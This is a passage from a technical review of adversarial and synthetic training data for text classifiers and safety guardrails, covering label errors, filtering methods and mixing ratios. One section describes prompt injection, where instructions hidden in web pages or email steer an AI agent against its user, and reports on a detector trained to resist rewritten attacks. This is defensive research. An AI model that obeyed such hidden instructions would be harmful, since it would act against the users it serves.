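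The usual protection against collapse is a penalty on drift, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which they set at β = 0.01. It doesn't catch wrong labels, because a mislabelled question can still be fluent. Their formula measures the generator's drift from its version in the previous round, so small changes can add up over several rounds. Measuring drift from the original version would prevent this. Any strong penalty also discourages the strange spellings and disguises that real attackers use.

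### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

The cut in step 2 is meant to remove outliers and errors. Ilin and colleagues chose 20% as a rule of thumb and did not compare other values. In the example with 90% accuracy, the guardrail disagreed with the label on 14% of examples, and with two classes these are the 14% with the highest loss. Dropping the top 20% would therefore remove at least nine in ten of the wrong labels, along with every correctly labelled example that the guardrail got wrong. The other wrong labels could remain because the guardrail predicts the same wrong class, which keeps their loss low.

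How much harm this does depends on why the examples are hard. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* lists outliers and atypical cases as causes besides wrong labels. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested whether wrong labels were the cause in data on which of two answers people prefer. It sorted the examples by loss and reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. If most of those labels had been wrong, training on the reversed ones should have worked better, but it did not.

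Tracking the classifier's predictions on each example throughout training helps find wrong labels better than measuring the loss once. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that a classifier of skin lesions stayed uncertain about both mislabelled images and hard images with correct labels. Its predictions usually contradicted the wrong labels throughout training, but fluctuated on the hard images. A developer can record after every pass whether the classifier's prediction matches each label, and send examples with persistent mismatches to a person for review. The developer should not delete these examples automatically, because a generator that has found a real weakness in the classifier will also produce correctly labelled examples that the classifier keeps getting wrong.

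Another option is to keep suspect examples but limit their influence. The slope of the loss $-\log p$ is $-1/p$, so it is about 100 times steeper when the classifier gives the assigned label a probability of 0.01 than when it gives 0.99. The loss functions in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) flatten or reverse this slope for examples that are probably mislabelled, so these examples stop pulling the classifier towards their assigned labels. Correctly labelled but very hard examples lose their influence too.

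Ilin and colleagues propose a way to find a cutoff from the data. They train the guardrail to minimize

$$L_n - H, \qquad H = -\sum_n p_n \log p_n,$$

where $L_n$ is the ordinary loss on example $n$ and $H$ is the entropy of the losses in the batch. After training has converged, they plot a histogram of the losses. On WildGuard it showed three separate humps, which they interpret as the two classes and a group of anomalies. They fit a bell curve to each hump and drop the examples in the one with the highest loss.

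Cleaning the training data in this way raised F1 from 0.492 to 0.589 on ToxicChat, from 0.829 to 0.867 on WildGuard and from 0.846 to 0.988 on HarmBench, but the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat fell slightly, from 0.442 to 0.434. The theory behind the method is also doubtful. Ilin and colleagues argue that maximizing entropy produces bell curves. They don't spell out what $p_n$ is, but if it is an example's share of the total loss, $H$ is largest when all the losses are equal. The humps are therefore an observation from one dataset, and a developer should read a sample from the third hump before deleting it.

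### Comparing generated examples with real ones

A filter can also select generated prompts by their similarity to real data instead of by their loss. Ilin and colleagues used a small safety model to turn each prompt into a vector. They kept a synthetic prompt if its cosine similarity to real validation prompts of the same class was at least 0.60. On a million synthetic prompts based on ToxicChat, the filter raised the guardrail's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.56 to 0.79.

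This is the largest gain from any of their filters, but it has more than one possible cause. The filter favours prompts that resemble ToxicChat, and the test prompts come from ToxicChat. It also shrinks the training set, and in their experiments a smaller unfiltered set did slightly better on this test than the full set of one million.

Similarity is only an indirect check on labels. A question about how to kill a frozen program may be similar enough to real requests for violence to pass the filter with the incorrect label "unsafe". The filter also discards attacks unlike any in the real data, which are one of the main reasons to use a generator.

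### Asking several language models

A more direct check is to have other language models label each example. Ilin and colleagues took a majority vote of the models' labels and dropped an example if the vote confidently contradicted its original label, or if that label was "unsafe" and the models didn't label it that way. They don't report what this step added by itself.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents from the Chinese company Ant Group, uses more models. For training data, 74 language models write examples, and a separate model labels each one. The developers discard every example on which writer and labeller disagree, and later have a larger model relabel the rest. Seven models vote on each test example, which needs four matching verdicts to be kept. With seven yes-or-no verdicts, one side always has at least four, so this rule rejects an example only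 when some model gives no usable verdict. Requiring six of seven would remove more doubtful cases, but many of those would be subtle examples with correct labels.

Language models share training data and make similar mistakes, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent errors, seven models that were each right 90% of the time would produce a wrong majority on only 0.3% of examples. Three of the seven voters in *SingGuard-NSFA* are Qwen models, and the guardrail itself is built on Qwen, so the guardrail's errors may match some errors in the test labels.

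Language models are also less reliable on text written to deceive a model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses that other language models gave, mostly under attack. The judges did little better than chance, although developers had reported close agreement between judges and people on ordinary data. The comparison is hard because it includes only responses that a fifth judge had already marked as harmful. People considered 5,205 of those responses (78%) harmless.

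Selection explains part of that error rate. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request and kept the responses a judge flagged as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag about 100 of 10,000 failed attempts. Similarly, when a generator writes thousands of prompts and keeps those that pass a label check and fool the classifier, it selects for the check's errors.

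### Checking the label before giving the reward

Filtering generated examples protects the classifier's training data, but the generator is still rewarded for the rejected ones and will write more of them. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes this problem in a generator that attacks language models. When the reward came only from a harmfulness judge, the generator drifted away from the request it was supposed to disguise. The remedy was to set the reward to zero unless the attack was similar enough to the original request.

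A developer of a classifier could do the same with a label check:

$$R(\tilde{x}, y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{the check confirms } y] \cdot \big(-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

A prompt with a detectably wrong label then gets zero reward, however high its loss. If rewards are standardized within each batch, zero can still be above average, so giving rejected prompts the lowest reward in the batch is safer. DuoGuard's filter has a similar effect because it never marks a prompt as preferred if the prompt's harmfulness contradicts its label. The generator can still get reward by exploiting errors in the check, so the check should be independent of the classifier and stronger than it.

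### Human checks of synonym substitutions

Rules set the label in advance, but people often disagree with the result. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether an attack had preserved the meaning of a review. They had proposed a minimum of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling" but kept the positive label.

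A text can change its meaning and keep its label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, therefore asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative. Participants gave the expected label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The nine attacks differed widely:

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Altered texts with the expected label (%) |
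|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | 85.9 |

For BAE and CLARE, the labels were little more accurate than chance. This supports Yoo and Qi's suspicion that masked language models caused the loss of accuracy in their A2T-MLM experiments. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers also tended to say that the replacement words did not keep the meaning. Labels on TextFooler's examples were nearly as accurate as those on the original texts, despite its poor rating for meaning, because a clumsy review can still be clearly positive. In textual entailment, a change in meaning is more likely to make the label wrong.

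Newer attacks still produce texts that people label differently from the originals. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack designed to change few words, and ten volunteers labelled its output alongside that of four older attacks. On single sentences from film reviews, they gave the original label to 70.4% of the new attack's texts and to between 62.8% and 67.5% of the others'. On longer IMDB reviews, the new attack reached 90.6%. A long review contains other clues to its sentiment, so one bad word swap is less likely to reverse it than to reverse a short sentence. GPT-4o's labels gave similar percentages, so a language model may be adequate for checking sentiment labels, even though such models do badly on attacked safety data.

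### Why synonym rules fail, and what repairs cost

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles. In 75.4% of cases, the new word was a synonym for a different sense of the original, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". Only about 20% matched the right sense. They identified senses with an automatic tool that makes mistakes. A wrong sense also seldom changes an article's topic, so the share of wrong labels must be much lower than 75%. Looking up the sense before choosing a synonym would still remove many of the wrong-sense swaps.

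The usual filters don't catch this fault. Chiang and Lee found that similarity between counter-fitted word vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but separates right word senses from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. A sentence encoder rated sentences with antonyms about as similar to the original as those with true synonyms. When they added an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per text, a grammar checker reported fewer than one error per text.

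Morris and colleagues made TextFooler's filters much stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and that between sentences to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. People then agreed on average that the changed sentences kept their meaning, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Many of the earlier successes were evidently invalid, although thresholds this strict must also reject some good paraphrases. The original attack produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 training sentences, and the strict one produced 825. Adding the original attack's examples to the training data slightly lowered clean accuracy, while adding the strict attack's examples slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT measurably more robust.

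In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) measured what a label filter discards. They ran 25 variants of word and character attacks against toxic-comment classifiers, producing 936,742 altered texts. Some were no longer toxic, such as one in which "incompetent idiots" running Seattle had become "capable geeks". They removed duplicates and ungrammatical or unnatural texts, then kept only those labeled toxic by both a prompted language model and a small classifier fine-tuned on a few thousand human labels.

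People checked 200 texts at each stage. The label filter raised the share that was actually toxic from 88.0% to 94.2% and reduced the number of texts from 401,782 to 264,672. By these figures, it removed about 104,000 correctly labeled texts and 33,000 mislabeled ones, a ratio of roughly three to one.

The filtering changed robustness very little. Zhu and colleagues trained DistilBERT on ordinary comments plus equal numbers of filtered or unfiltered attacks. The attack success rate on filtered test texts fell from 75.0% to 14.6% with filtered training data and to 16.6% with unfiltered data. For a second classifier, unfiltered data did slightly better.

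The balance between classes mattered more. After training on altered toxic texts alone, DistilBERT wrongly flagged 75.1% of altered harmless texts, up from 56.4%. Adding enough altered harmless texts to balance the toxic ones lowered this to 53.0%, while the attack success rate stayed at 16.3%. Checking labels would not have revealed this problem, because an unbalanced training set can make a classifier flag too many harmless texts even when every label is correct.

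### Repeated errors and shifting errors

A faulty rule makes the same mistake wherever it applies. Morris and colleagues found 294 cases of "a" before a plural noun (as in "a grates, lanky flick") in 3,115 altered texts, compared with 20 in the originals. Adding one condition to the rule would prevent all of them. Such faults are also easy to find. If a synonym pair gives the wrong label in 30% of sentences, a person who reads ten of its outputs has a 97% chance of seeing at least one error.

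Rules preserve labels less reliably when a search picks hard examples, though the search can't invent new kinds of edit. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people gave the same sentiment label before and after a synonym swap for 85% of ordinary reviews, but for 71% of already altered reviews that a search had chosen because the swap fooled the classifier. Selection probably accounts for part of that gap, and the earlier alterations may also have made the reviews harder to read. A developer should therefore check both the edits that the search selects and a random sample of what the rule can produce.

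A generator's errors can't be traced to a single line of code, and they change as it trains. It may write harmless questions under the label "unsafe" in one round and gibberish in the next. The developer therefore has to repeat the check after every update, using the examples that will enter the training set. In the calculation at the start of this section, 5% of all generated labels were wrong, but a third were wrong among the examples that fooled the classifier. A random sample of the generator's output would badly understate the error rate among those examples.

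About 200 human labels per round are enough to notice a large change in the label error rate. If humans find 10 wrong labels among the 200 examples, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 9%. If the rate clearly rises between rounds, the developer can go back to the previous generator and improve the label check before continuing. Ilin and colleagues would have had a better guardrail on ToxicChat, by both metrics, if they had stopped before reinforcement learning.

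## How much generated data to mix with the original

Rules can generate far more examples than the original dataset contains. Kang and colleagues count 17,258,314 ways to apply their lexical rules. If that count covers the full SNLI training set of about 550,000 pairs, it is about 31 edits per pair. A classifier trained on all of them would learn mostly from one-word swaps and very little from the pairs people wrote.

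The labels would also be skewed towards neutral. When an edit to a premise or hypothesis is combined with an existing pair, ten of the twelve defined label combinations give neutral. Suppose a third of the original pairs and 80% of the generated ones are neutral. With one generated example per original, 57% of the training data would be neutral, and the classifier would learn to favour that label on uncertain examples.

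### Drawing a new sample for every batch

Kang and colleagues therefore use only a small sample of the possible examples. For each batch of original pairs, they proceed as follows:

1. For each premise and hypothesis, pick three applicable rules at random from each source.
2. Apply these rules, and have the neural generators write one new hypothesis per label for each premise.
3. Draw a sample from the results in which the labels have the same proportions as in the batch. Its size is at most α times the size of the batch.
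4. Update the classifier on the original pairs and the sample together, then start again with the next batch.

A single sentence pair yields up to 18 edits, because three rules from each of three lexical resources can apply to each of the two sentences. Many of these edits give both a first-order and a second-order example. At α = 1, an average of one generated example per pair enters training. Matching the label proportions also removes some errors, because the doubtful entries in the label table are all neutral.

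Drawing new samples for every batch keeps the classifier from memorizing a few word pairs. A 1% subsample of SNLI has about 5,500 sentence pairs, so a fixed sample at α = 1 would contain at most 5,500 edits, and the classifier would see the same ones in all 30 passes. Resampling for every batch raises the limit to 165,000 edits over the 30 passes.

Kang and colleagues chose α by accuracy on validation data, which gave 1.0 for SNLI and 0.5 for SciTail. Very small values had little effect. In tests with values from 0.5 to 3.0, accuracy fell quickly above 1.0, which they attribute to generated examples overwhelming the original ones. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since a higher α adds more mislabeled examples. They used a single α for rules and generators together and judged it by ordinary accuracy, so their values don't show the best ratio for either source, or for robustness.

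### How wrong labels build up

For every original example, the mixture contains α generated ones. If q is their label correctness, α(1 − q) of them have the wrong label. Assuming that all the original labels are right, the share of wrong labels in the mixture is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-q)}{1+\alpha}.$$

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) give some realistic values of q in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*. They trained two generators to imitate entailment examples that people had written to fool a classifier. One generator takes the intended label as part of its input, while a small classifier steers the other towards the intended label as it writes each word. They then checked by hand 100 outputs from each generator and 100 examples that TextFooler had made from the same human-written attacks.

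| Source | Label correctness q | Wrong labels at α = 0.5 (%) | At α = 1 (%) | At α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with steering | 0.78 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 16.5 |
| TextFooler | 0.51 | 16.3 | 24.5 | 36.8 |
| Generator with label as input | 0.39 | 20.3 | 30.5 | 45.8 |

The share rises steeply at first and then levels off towards 1 − q. A developer who wants to keep it below some limit w can solve the formula for the largest permissible ratio:

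$$\alpha = \frac{w}{1-q-w}.$$

For a limit of 10%, this gives a maximum ratio of 0.83 for the generator with steering, 0.26 for TextFooler and 0.20 for the other generator. If 1 − q is at or below w, any ratio is acceptable. The maximum ratio is sensitive to errors in q. If q is measured as 0.78 from 100 checked examples, its true value could plausibly be between 0.70 and 0.86, which would put the maximum ratio between 0.5 and 2.5.

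Some of the original labels are also wrong. If we count every disagreement that Dyrmishi and colleagues found between people's labels and the expected ones as an error, 11% of the labels on their reviews are wrong before any altered reviews are added, and 20% are wrong at α = 1.

The formula also gives only an average. Suppose harmless questions with violent words make up 1% of a guardrail's original data, all correctly labelled "safe", and 10% of the generated data, all wrongly labelled "unsafe". At α = 1, only 5% of all labels are wrong, but among these questions wrong labels outnumber right ones ten to one. The right labels are in the majority only if α is below 0.1.

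A source with a low q can still help. Sinha and colleagues tested their classifiers on a later round of human-written attacks. Accuracy was 32.5% without generated data, 27.9% with TextFooler's examples and 39.1% with examples from the generator that had the worst labels. The benefit of that generator's examples evidently outweighed the harm from their label errors.

### Letting the classifier's errors set the amount

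For DuoGuard, Deng and colleagues added only the prompts that the current classifier got wrong, rather than fixing a ratio. The amount of new data shrinks as the classifier improves, but the share of wrong labels can grow. Suppose that 5% of the generated labels are wrong, as in the earlier example, and that the generator writes eight examples per original, with no filter to remove the mislabelled ones. If the classifier is 90% accurate, α is 1.12 and 17% of the labels in the mixture are wrong. At 98% accuracy, α falls to 0.54, but the share of wrong labels rises to 25%.

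Studies that concentrated on hard examples from existing guardrail data report modest gains. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a guardrail classified each training example four times and got 85% of them right every time. Retraining it with extra copies of the examples it got right two or three times brought a marginal improvement. Leaving out the examples it always got wrong probably kept out many labelling errors. In *DT-Guard* (2026), fine-tuning a guardrail on examples it kept getting wrong raised its average F1 from 0.860 to 0.864. A later stage used examples it sometimes got right and raised F1 to 0.878, but that stage also changed the training method to preference optimization.

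### Changing the weight instead of the number

A developer can also change the weight of generated examples in the loss. If each has w times the weight of an original example, the effective ratio is wα, which replaces α in the formula for wrong labels. Three generated examples per original, each with a weight of one third, have the same total weight as one at full weight, but they offer more variety and take more computation. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, choose such a weight using the loss on held-out data.

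Another option is to train two models and average their parameters. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guardrail that checks a response while a language model is still generating it. They trained it on 478,532 responses, then generated more that targeted its errors. The final version used 106,043 of these, or about 0.22 for each original response. In an early round, retraining from scratch on both sets lowered average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 70.7, and fine-tuning the first model on only the new data lowered it to 69.1. Averaging the parameters of the first and fine-tuned models worked much better, and the released averaged model scored 83.6.

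That comparison is biased toward averaging, because the failed attempts used an earlier version of the new data. The developers also collected many of the errors from the six benchmarks, so the guardrail may do less well on other data. Still, averaging is practical because a developer could try different weights for the two models in minutes, without retraining. Lenin and colleagues weighted them equally.

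A small amount of one-sided data can make a guardrail miss many more unsafe responses. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe, equal to 4% of their base data, without adding matching unsafe responses. The false positive rate halved, but the share of unsafe responses that the guardrail caught fell by 17 percentage points.

### A share of the loss

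An attacker can hide an instruction, for instance to transfer money, in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent reads, and this can make the agent act against its user. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a small classifier that labels each sentence benign or malicious, so that a program can delete the malicious ones before the agent reads the text. The classifier takes two vectors as input, one for the sentence and one that measures how much the sentence changes the combined meaning of the user's request and the document.

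To make the classifier harder to evade, they trained it further on

$$\lambda L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{orig}},$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the average loss on the original data and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the average loss on adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues call the share α, but it is not a mixing ratio. A share λ corresponds to a ratio of λ/(1 − λ). A share of 1 means training without any original data, while a mixing ratio of 1 means equal amounts of both.

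One study compared two sources of adversarial examples. The first added noise to the vectors of malicious sentences, using a gradient step to find a direction that harms the classifier's performance, and recalculated the noise for every batch as the classifier changed. The altered vectors may not correspond to any possible text. For the second, a language model paraphrased each malicious instruction in seven styles, three times per style, before training began. These paraphrases are real text, but they were not adapted to the classifier.

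In the tests, another language model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the results of earlier attempts to get past the classifier. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, then the percentage of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDyn has longer and more complex tasks than AgentDojo.

| Share λ | AgentDojo, noise | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDyn, noise | AgentDyn, paraphrases |
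|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 36.7 / 8.6 | 36.7 / 8.6 |
| 0.001 | 58.3 / 7.6 | 58.8 / 8.1 | 27.3 / 10.7 | 27.8 / 10.4 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 6.6 | 57.1 / 6.6 | 26.3 / 8.1 | 26.7 / 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 24.7 / 6.9 | 26.1 / 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 / 1.9 | 24.6 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 41.5 / 2.1 | 20.5 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

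A share of generated data that suits one source can be far too high for another. Liu and colleagues conclude that noise and paraphrases offer nearly the same trade-off, with paraphrases preserving slightly more of the agent's usefulness, but this holds only up to a share of 0.01. Beyond that, more noise has little effect on AgentDojo, while more paraphrases stop every attack but make the agent fail at increasingly many ordinary tasks. At a paraphrase share of 0.1, the agent completed no AgentDyn tasks, presumably because the classifier deleted text that the agent needed.

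The useful shares of adversarial examples are small, probably because the classifier had already learned the original data well. If its average loss is 0.01 on the original data and 2 on the adversarial examples, a 1% share of adversarial examples contributes two thirds of the total loss.

The row for λ = 0 is a poor baseline because that classifier had no further training. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 9 percentage points fewer tasks at λ = 0.001 than at λ = 0, and so small a share of generated data can't explain the drop by itself. The extra training may be responsible, or the measurements may be noisy. Raising the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 also lowered the completion rate, from 36.7% to 23.3%, even though a higher threshold should delete fewer sentences.

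The best share also depends on the application. With paraphrases at a share of 0.05, the agent still completed 56% of banking tasks, and successful attacks fell from 5.6% to zero. On GitHub tasks, the same share cut completed tasks from 50% to 5%, while successful attacks fell only from 8.3% to 4.3%.

### More data helps some tests and hurts others

Ilin and colleagues varied the volume of synthetic prompts that they added to their guardrail's training data. Half of the prompts were safe and half unsafe. A fifth were paraphrases of existing prompts, and a language model wrote the rest from scratch. The guardrail's F1 scores were:

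| Prompts added | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 200,000 | 0.650 | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| 500,000 | 0.661 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| 1 million | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.855 |

The first 100,000 prompts raised the ToxicChat score by almost 10 points, and adding more took away about a third of that gain. Adding so many unsafe prompts may have made the guardrail flag too much, as probably happened in the experiment with the fine-tuned generator. The steady rise in the HarmBench score fits this explanation. Matching the label proportions, as Kang and colleagues did, might have avoided some of the loss on ToxicChat.

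On WildGuard, F1 fell by 5 points but ended 2.6 points above its original value. The area under the precision-recall curve was below its original value of 0.899 at every volume, so the guardrail did not get better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. Ilin and colleagues report totals rather than ratios, but with 50,000 original examples, their sweep would run from α = 2 to α = 20. All but the smallest volume would then be above the range that Kang and colleagues tested.

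Studies that hold the total amount of data fixed test something different, because every generated example displaces an original one. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports that performance fell steadily as the generated share rose, on two tasks and with three models. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, found instead that 20–30% real and 70–80% synthetic data worked best for sorting patents into 64 categories. That corresponds to a mixing ratio between 2.3 and 4, so the decline above 1.0 in AdvEntuRe does not hold in general. The synthetic patent texts came from language models with billions of parameters, trained on far more text than AdvEntuRe's generators. Neither fixed-size result concerns accuracy under attack.

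### A procedure for choosing the ratios

Rules and generators differ in label correctness and variety, so each needs its own ratio. Let $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_g$ be the numbers of rule-based and generator-written examples per original example, and $q_r$ and $q_g$ their label correctness. The share of wrong labels is then

$$\frac{\alpha_r(1-q_r) + \alpha_g(1-q_g)}{1+\alpha_r+\alpha_g}.$$

With $\alpha_r = 1$, $q_r = 0.95$, $\alpha_g = 0.5$ and $q_g = 0.78$, it is 6.4%. A developer could choose the two ratios as follows:

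1. **Set aside two kinds of validation data.** One set consists of ordinary examples and measures clean accuracy. The other consists of attacked examples with labels that people have checked, and measures robust accuracy. It should include attacks that neither source produces, or the sweep will favour whichever source resembles the test. Neither set should contain edited versions of training texts.
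2. **Estimate q for each source.** Have people label about 200 of the examples that would actually enter training, and use the formula to rule out ratios that would add too many wrong labels.
3. **Match the label proportions** of the generated examples to those of the original data, and draw new rule-based examples for every batch.
4. **Vary one ratio at a time.** Try $\alpha_r$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 with $\alpha_g = 0$, then do the reverse. Use the same number of training steps for every setting, including zero, so that extra training does not pass for an effect of the generated data. Repeat each setting with several random seeds.
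5. **Test combinations near the two best values.** The best separate ratios may be too high together. On the full SNLI data, AdvEntuRe's classifier did worse with rules and generators than with rules alone.
6. **Fix the acceptable loss of clean accuracy in advance,** and choose the setting with the highest robust accuracy within that limit. At 85% accuracy, 2,000 validation examples give a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a limit of half a point needs a larger set. For a guardrail, choose a new threshold for each setting before comparing them.

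The ratio for rule-based perturbations can stay fixed as long as the rules don't change, but the ratio for an adaptive generator may have to change after every update. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a paraphrasing model trained to fool a classifier of financial news. In a small human check, the original model preserved the true label in every case, while the trained model preserved it in 59% of cases. At α = 1, this drop alone would raise the share of wrong labels in the mixed data from zero to about 20%. Keeping that share below 10% would require cutting the ratio to about 0.3.

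## What each source adds to accuracy when labelled data is scarce

Kang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rules and a generator. They trained the same entailment classifier with rule-based examples, with generator-written examples and with both, on training sets of several sizes. Nearly all of their results measure clean accuracy, not accuracy under attack.

The comparison dates from 2018 and uses the Decomposable Attention Model, which starts with pre-trained word vectors but learns everything else about sentences from its training set. Later studies used classifiers pre-trained on large amounts of text, and these gain much less from simple rules.

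### One classifier and four amounts of data

Kang and colleagues trained on 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of SNLI and of SciTail, a smaller dataset drawn from science questions. They also tried "retrofitted" word vectors, which are adjusted so that words linked in a resource such as WordNet lie closer together. This adds lexical knowledge without adding training examples. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

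| Training data | Pairs | Classifier alone | Retrofitted vectors | With generators | With rules | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI 1% | 5,493 | 57.68 | 57.04 | 58.35 | 60.45 | 59.33 |
| SNLI 10% | 54,936 | 75.03 | 73.45 | 75.66 | 77.11 | 76.03 |
| SNLI 50% | about 275,000 | 82.77 | 81.18 | 82.91 | 83.51 | 83.02 |
| SNLI 100% | 549,367 | 84.52 | 84.14 | 84.68 | 84.40 | 83.25 |
| SciTail 1% | 235 | 56.60 | 59.75 | 65.78 | 61.74 | 63.28 |
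| SciTail 10% | 2,359 | 60.84 | 67.99 | 70.77 | 66.53 | 66.78 |
| SciTail 50% | about 11,800 | 73.24 | 69.05 | 74.68 | 73.99 | 74.77 |
| SciTail 100% | 23,596 | 74.29 | 72.63 | 76.92 | 79.03 | 78.60 |

On SNLI, the rules helped most when data was scarce. They added 2.8 points of accuracy with 1% of the labelled data but no longer helped with all of it. The generators never added more than 0.7 points. With about 9,800 test pairs, the margin of error with 1% of the data is roughly one point, so the generators may not have helped at all.

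On SciTail, the generators raised accuracy more than the rules did when training data was scarce. With 1% of the data, the generators added 9.2 points and the rules 5.1. With 10%, they added 9.9 and 5.7. On the full set the rules helped more, reaching 79.03% accuracy, above the previous best of 77.3%.

Using both sources gave lower accuracy than using the better one alone in seven of the eight rows. The mixing ratio capped the total number of generated examples, so each source contributed fewer than it did alone. The combined runs were also the only ones in which the generators received feedback from the classifier, so either change could have caused the drop.

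The SciTail results for small samples are uncertain. About 60% of the test pairs are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have beaten the baseline at 1% and nearly matched it at 10%. Almost any change might help a classifier that has learned so little. At 10%, retrofitting alone added 7.2 points, more than the rules did, but its accuracy depended heavily on the resource, at 67.99% with one and 54.74% with another. Kang and colleagues note that SciTail accuracy fluctuates a lot on small samples, but they report one figure for each setting and no measure of spread.

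### Which rules and which generators helped

Kang and colleagues also tested each rule source and each generator separately, on 5% of SNLI and 10% of SciTail.

| Examples added | SNLI 5% | SciTail 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.18 | 60.84 |
| PPDB rules | 72.81 | 65.52 |
| SICK rules | 71.32 | 67.49 |
| WordNet rules | 71.54 | 64.67 |
| NEGATE | 71.15 | 69.05 |
| All rules | 71.31 | 64.16 |
| Entailment generator | 71.21 | 67.49 |
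| Contradiction generator | 71.76 | 68.95 |
| Neutral generator | 71.72 | – |
| All generators | 72.28 | 70.77 |

PPDB's paraphrases helped most on SNLI. Kang and colleagues say this is probably because crowd workers wrote many SNLI hypotheses by making minor changes to the premise. NEGATE helped most on SciTail, where a classifier with little data may learn to answer "entails" whenever two sentences share many words. Inserting "not" produces pairs that share almost all their words but do not entail each other, so this shortcut fails on them.

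On both datasets, combining all the rules gave lower accuracy than using the best single source. This may well be noise, because the classifier with all rules scores 64.16% on 10% of SciTail in this table and 66.53% in the previous one, a difference of 2.4 points between apparently identical set-ups. If the effect is real, a developer should test rule sources one at a time before combining them.

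Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to their size, arguing that generators copy plentiful data but add useful noise when data is scarce. The full-data SNLI result fits this explanation, but the results from smaller samples don't. The 1% SNLI sample falls in size between the 10% SciTail sample, where the generators added 9.9 points, and the full SciTail set, where they added 2.6. If size alone determined the gain, the gain on 1% of SNLI would fall between those figures, but it was only 0.7 points. The generators also added 3.1 points at 5% of SNLI, several times their gain at either 1% or 10%. Other differences between the datasets, or chance, must account for much of the pattern. No experiment tested the effect of noise directly, for instance by adding scrambled sentences instead of generated ones.

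### The negation test

One experiment comes closer to measuring robustness. Kang and colleagues tested their classifier on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain "not", "no", "never" or a word ending in "n't". It scored 76.64%, about 8 points below its accuracy on the whole test set, and 82.74% after training with NEGATE examples.

The improvement is about twelve pairs. With two independent samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of 8 points. Both classifiers were tested on the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise. How much more precise depends on how many answers went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which Kang and colleagues don't report.

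NEGATE also labels every pair it creates "contradicts", which is the right answer for 108 of the 201 test pairs. A classifier could therefore improve by learning that "not" signals a contradiction, without learning what negation does to a sentence. Accuracy on the 42 entailed pairs would help show whether this happened. For example, a classifier that relied on the shortcut would get the pair with the premise "several women are playing volleyball" and the hypothesis "this doesn't look like soccer" wrong. All 201 are ordinary test pairs that contain a negation, and nobody wrote them to fool the classifier.

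### Pre-training overtook these gains

Within a year, pre-trained classifiers had made far larger improvements on the same two datasets. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) reports results for BERT and for MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained further on nine language tasks. The table compares them with the best result from Kang and colleagues in each row.

| Training data | Best with rules or generators (%) | BERT (%) | MT-DNN (%) |
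|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI 1% | 60.5 | 78.1 | 85.2 |
| SNLI 10% | 77.1 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
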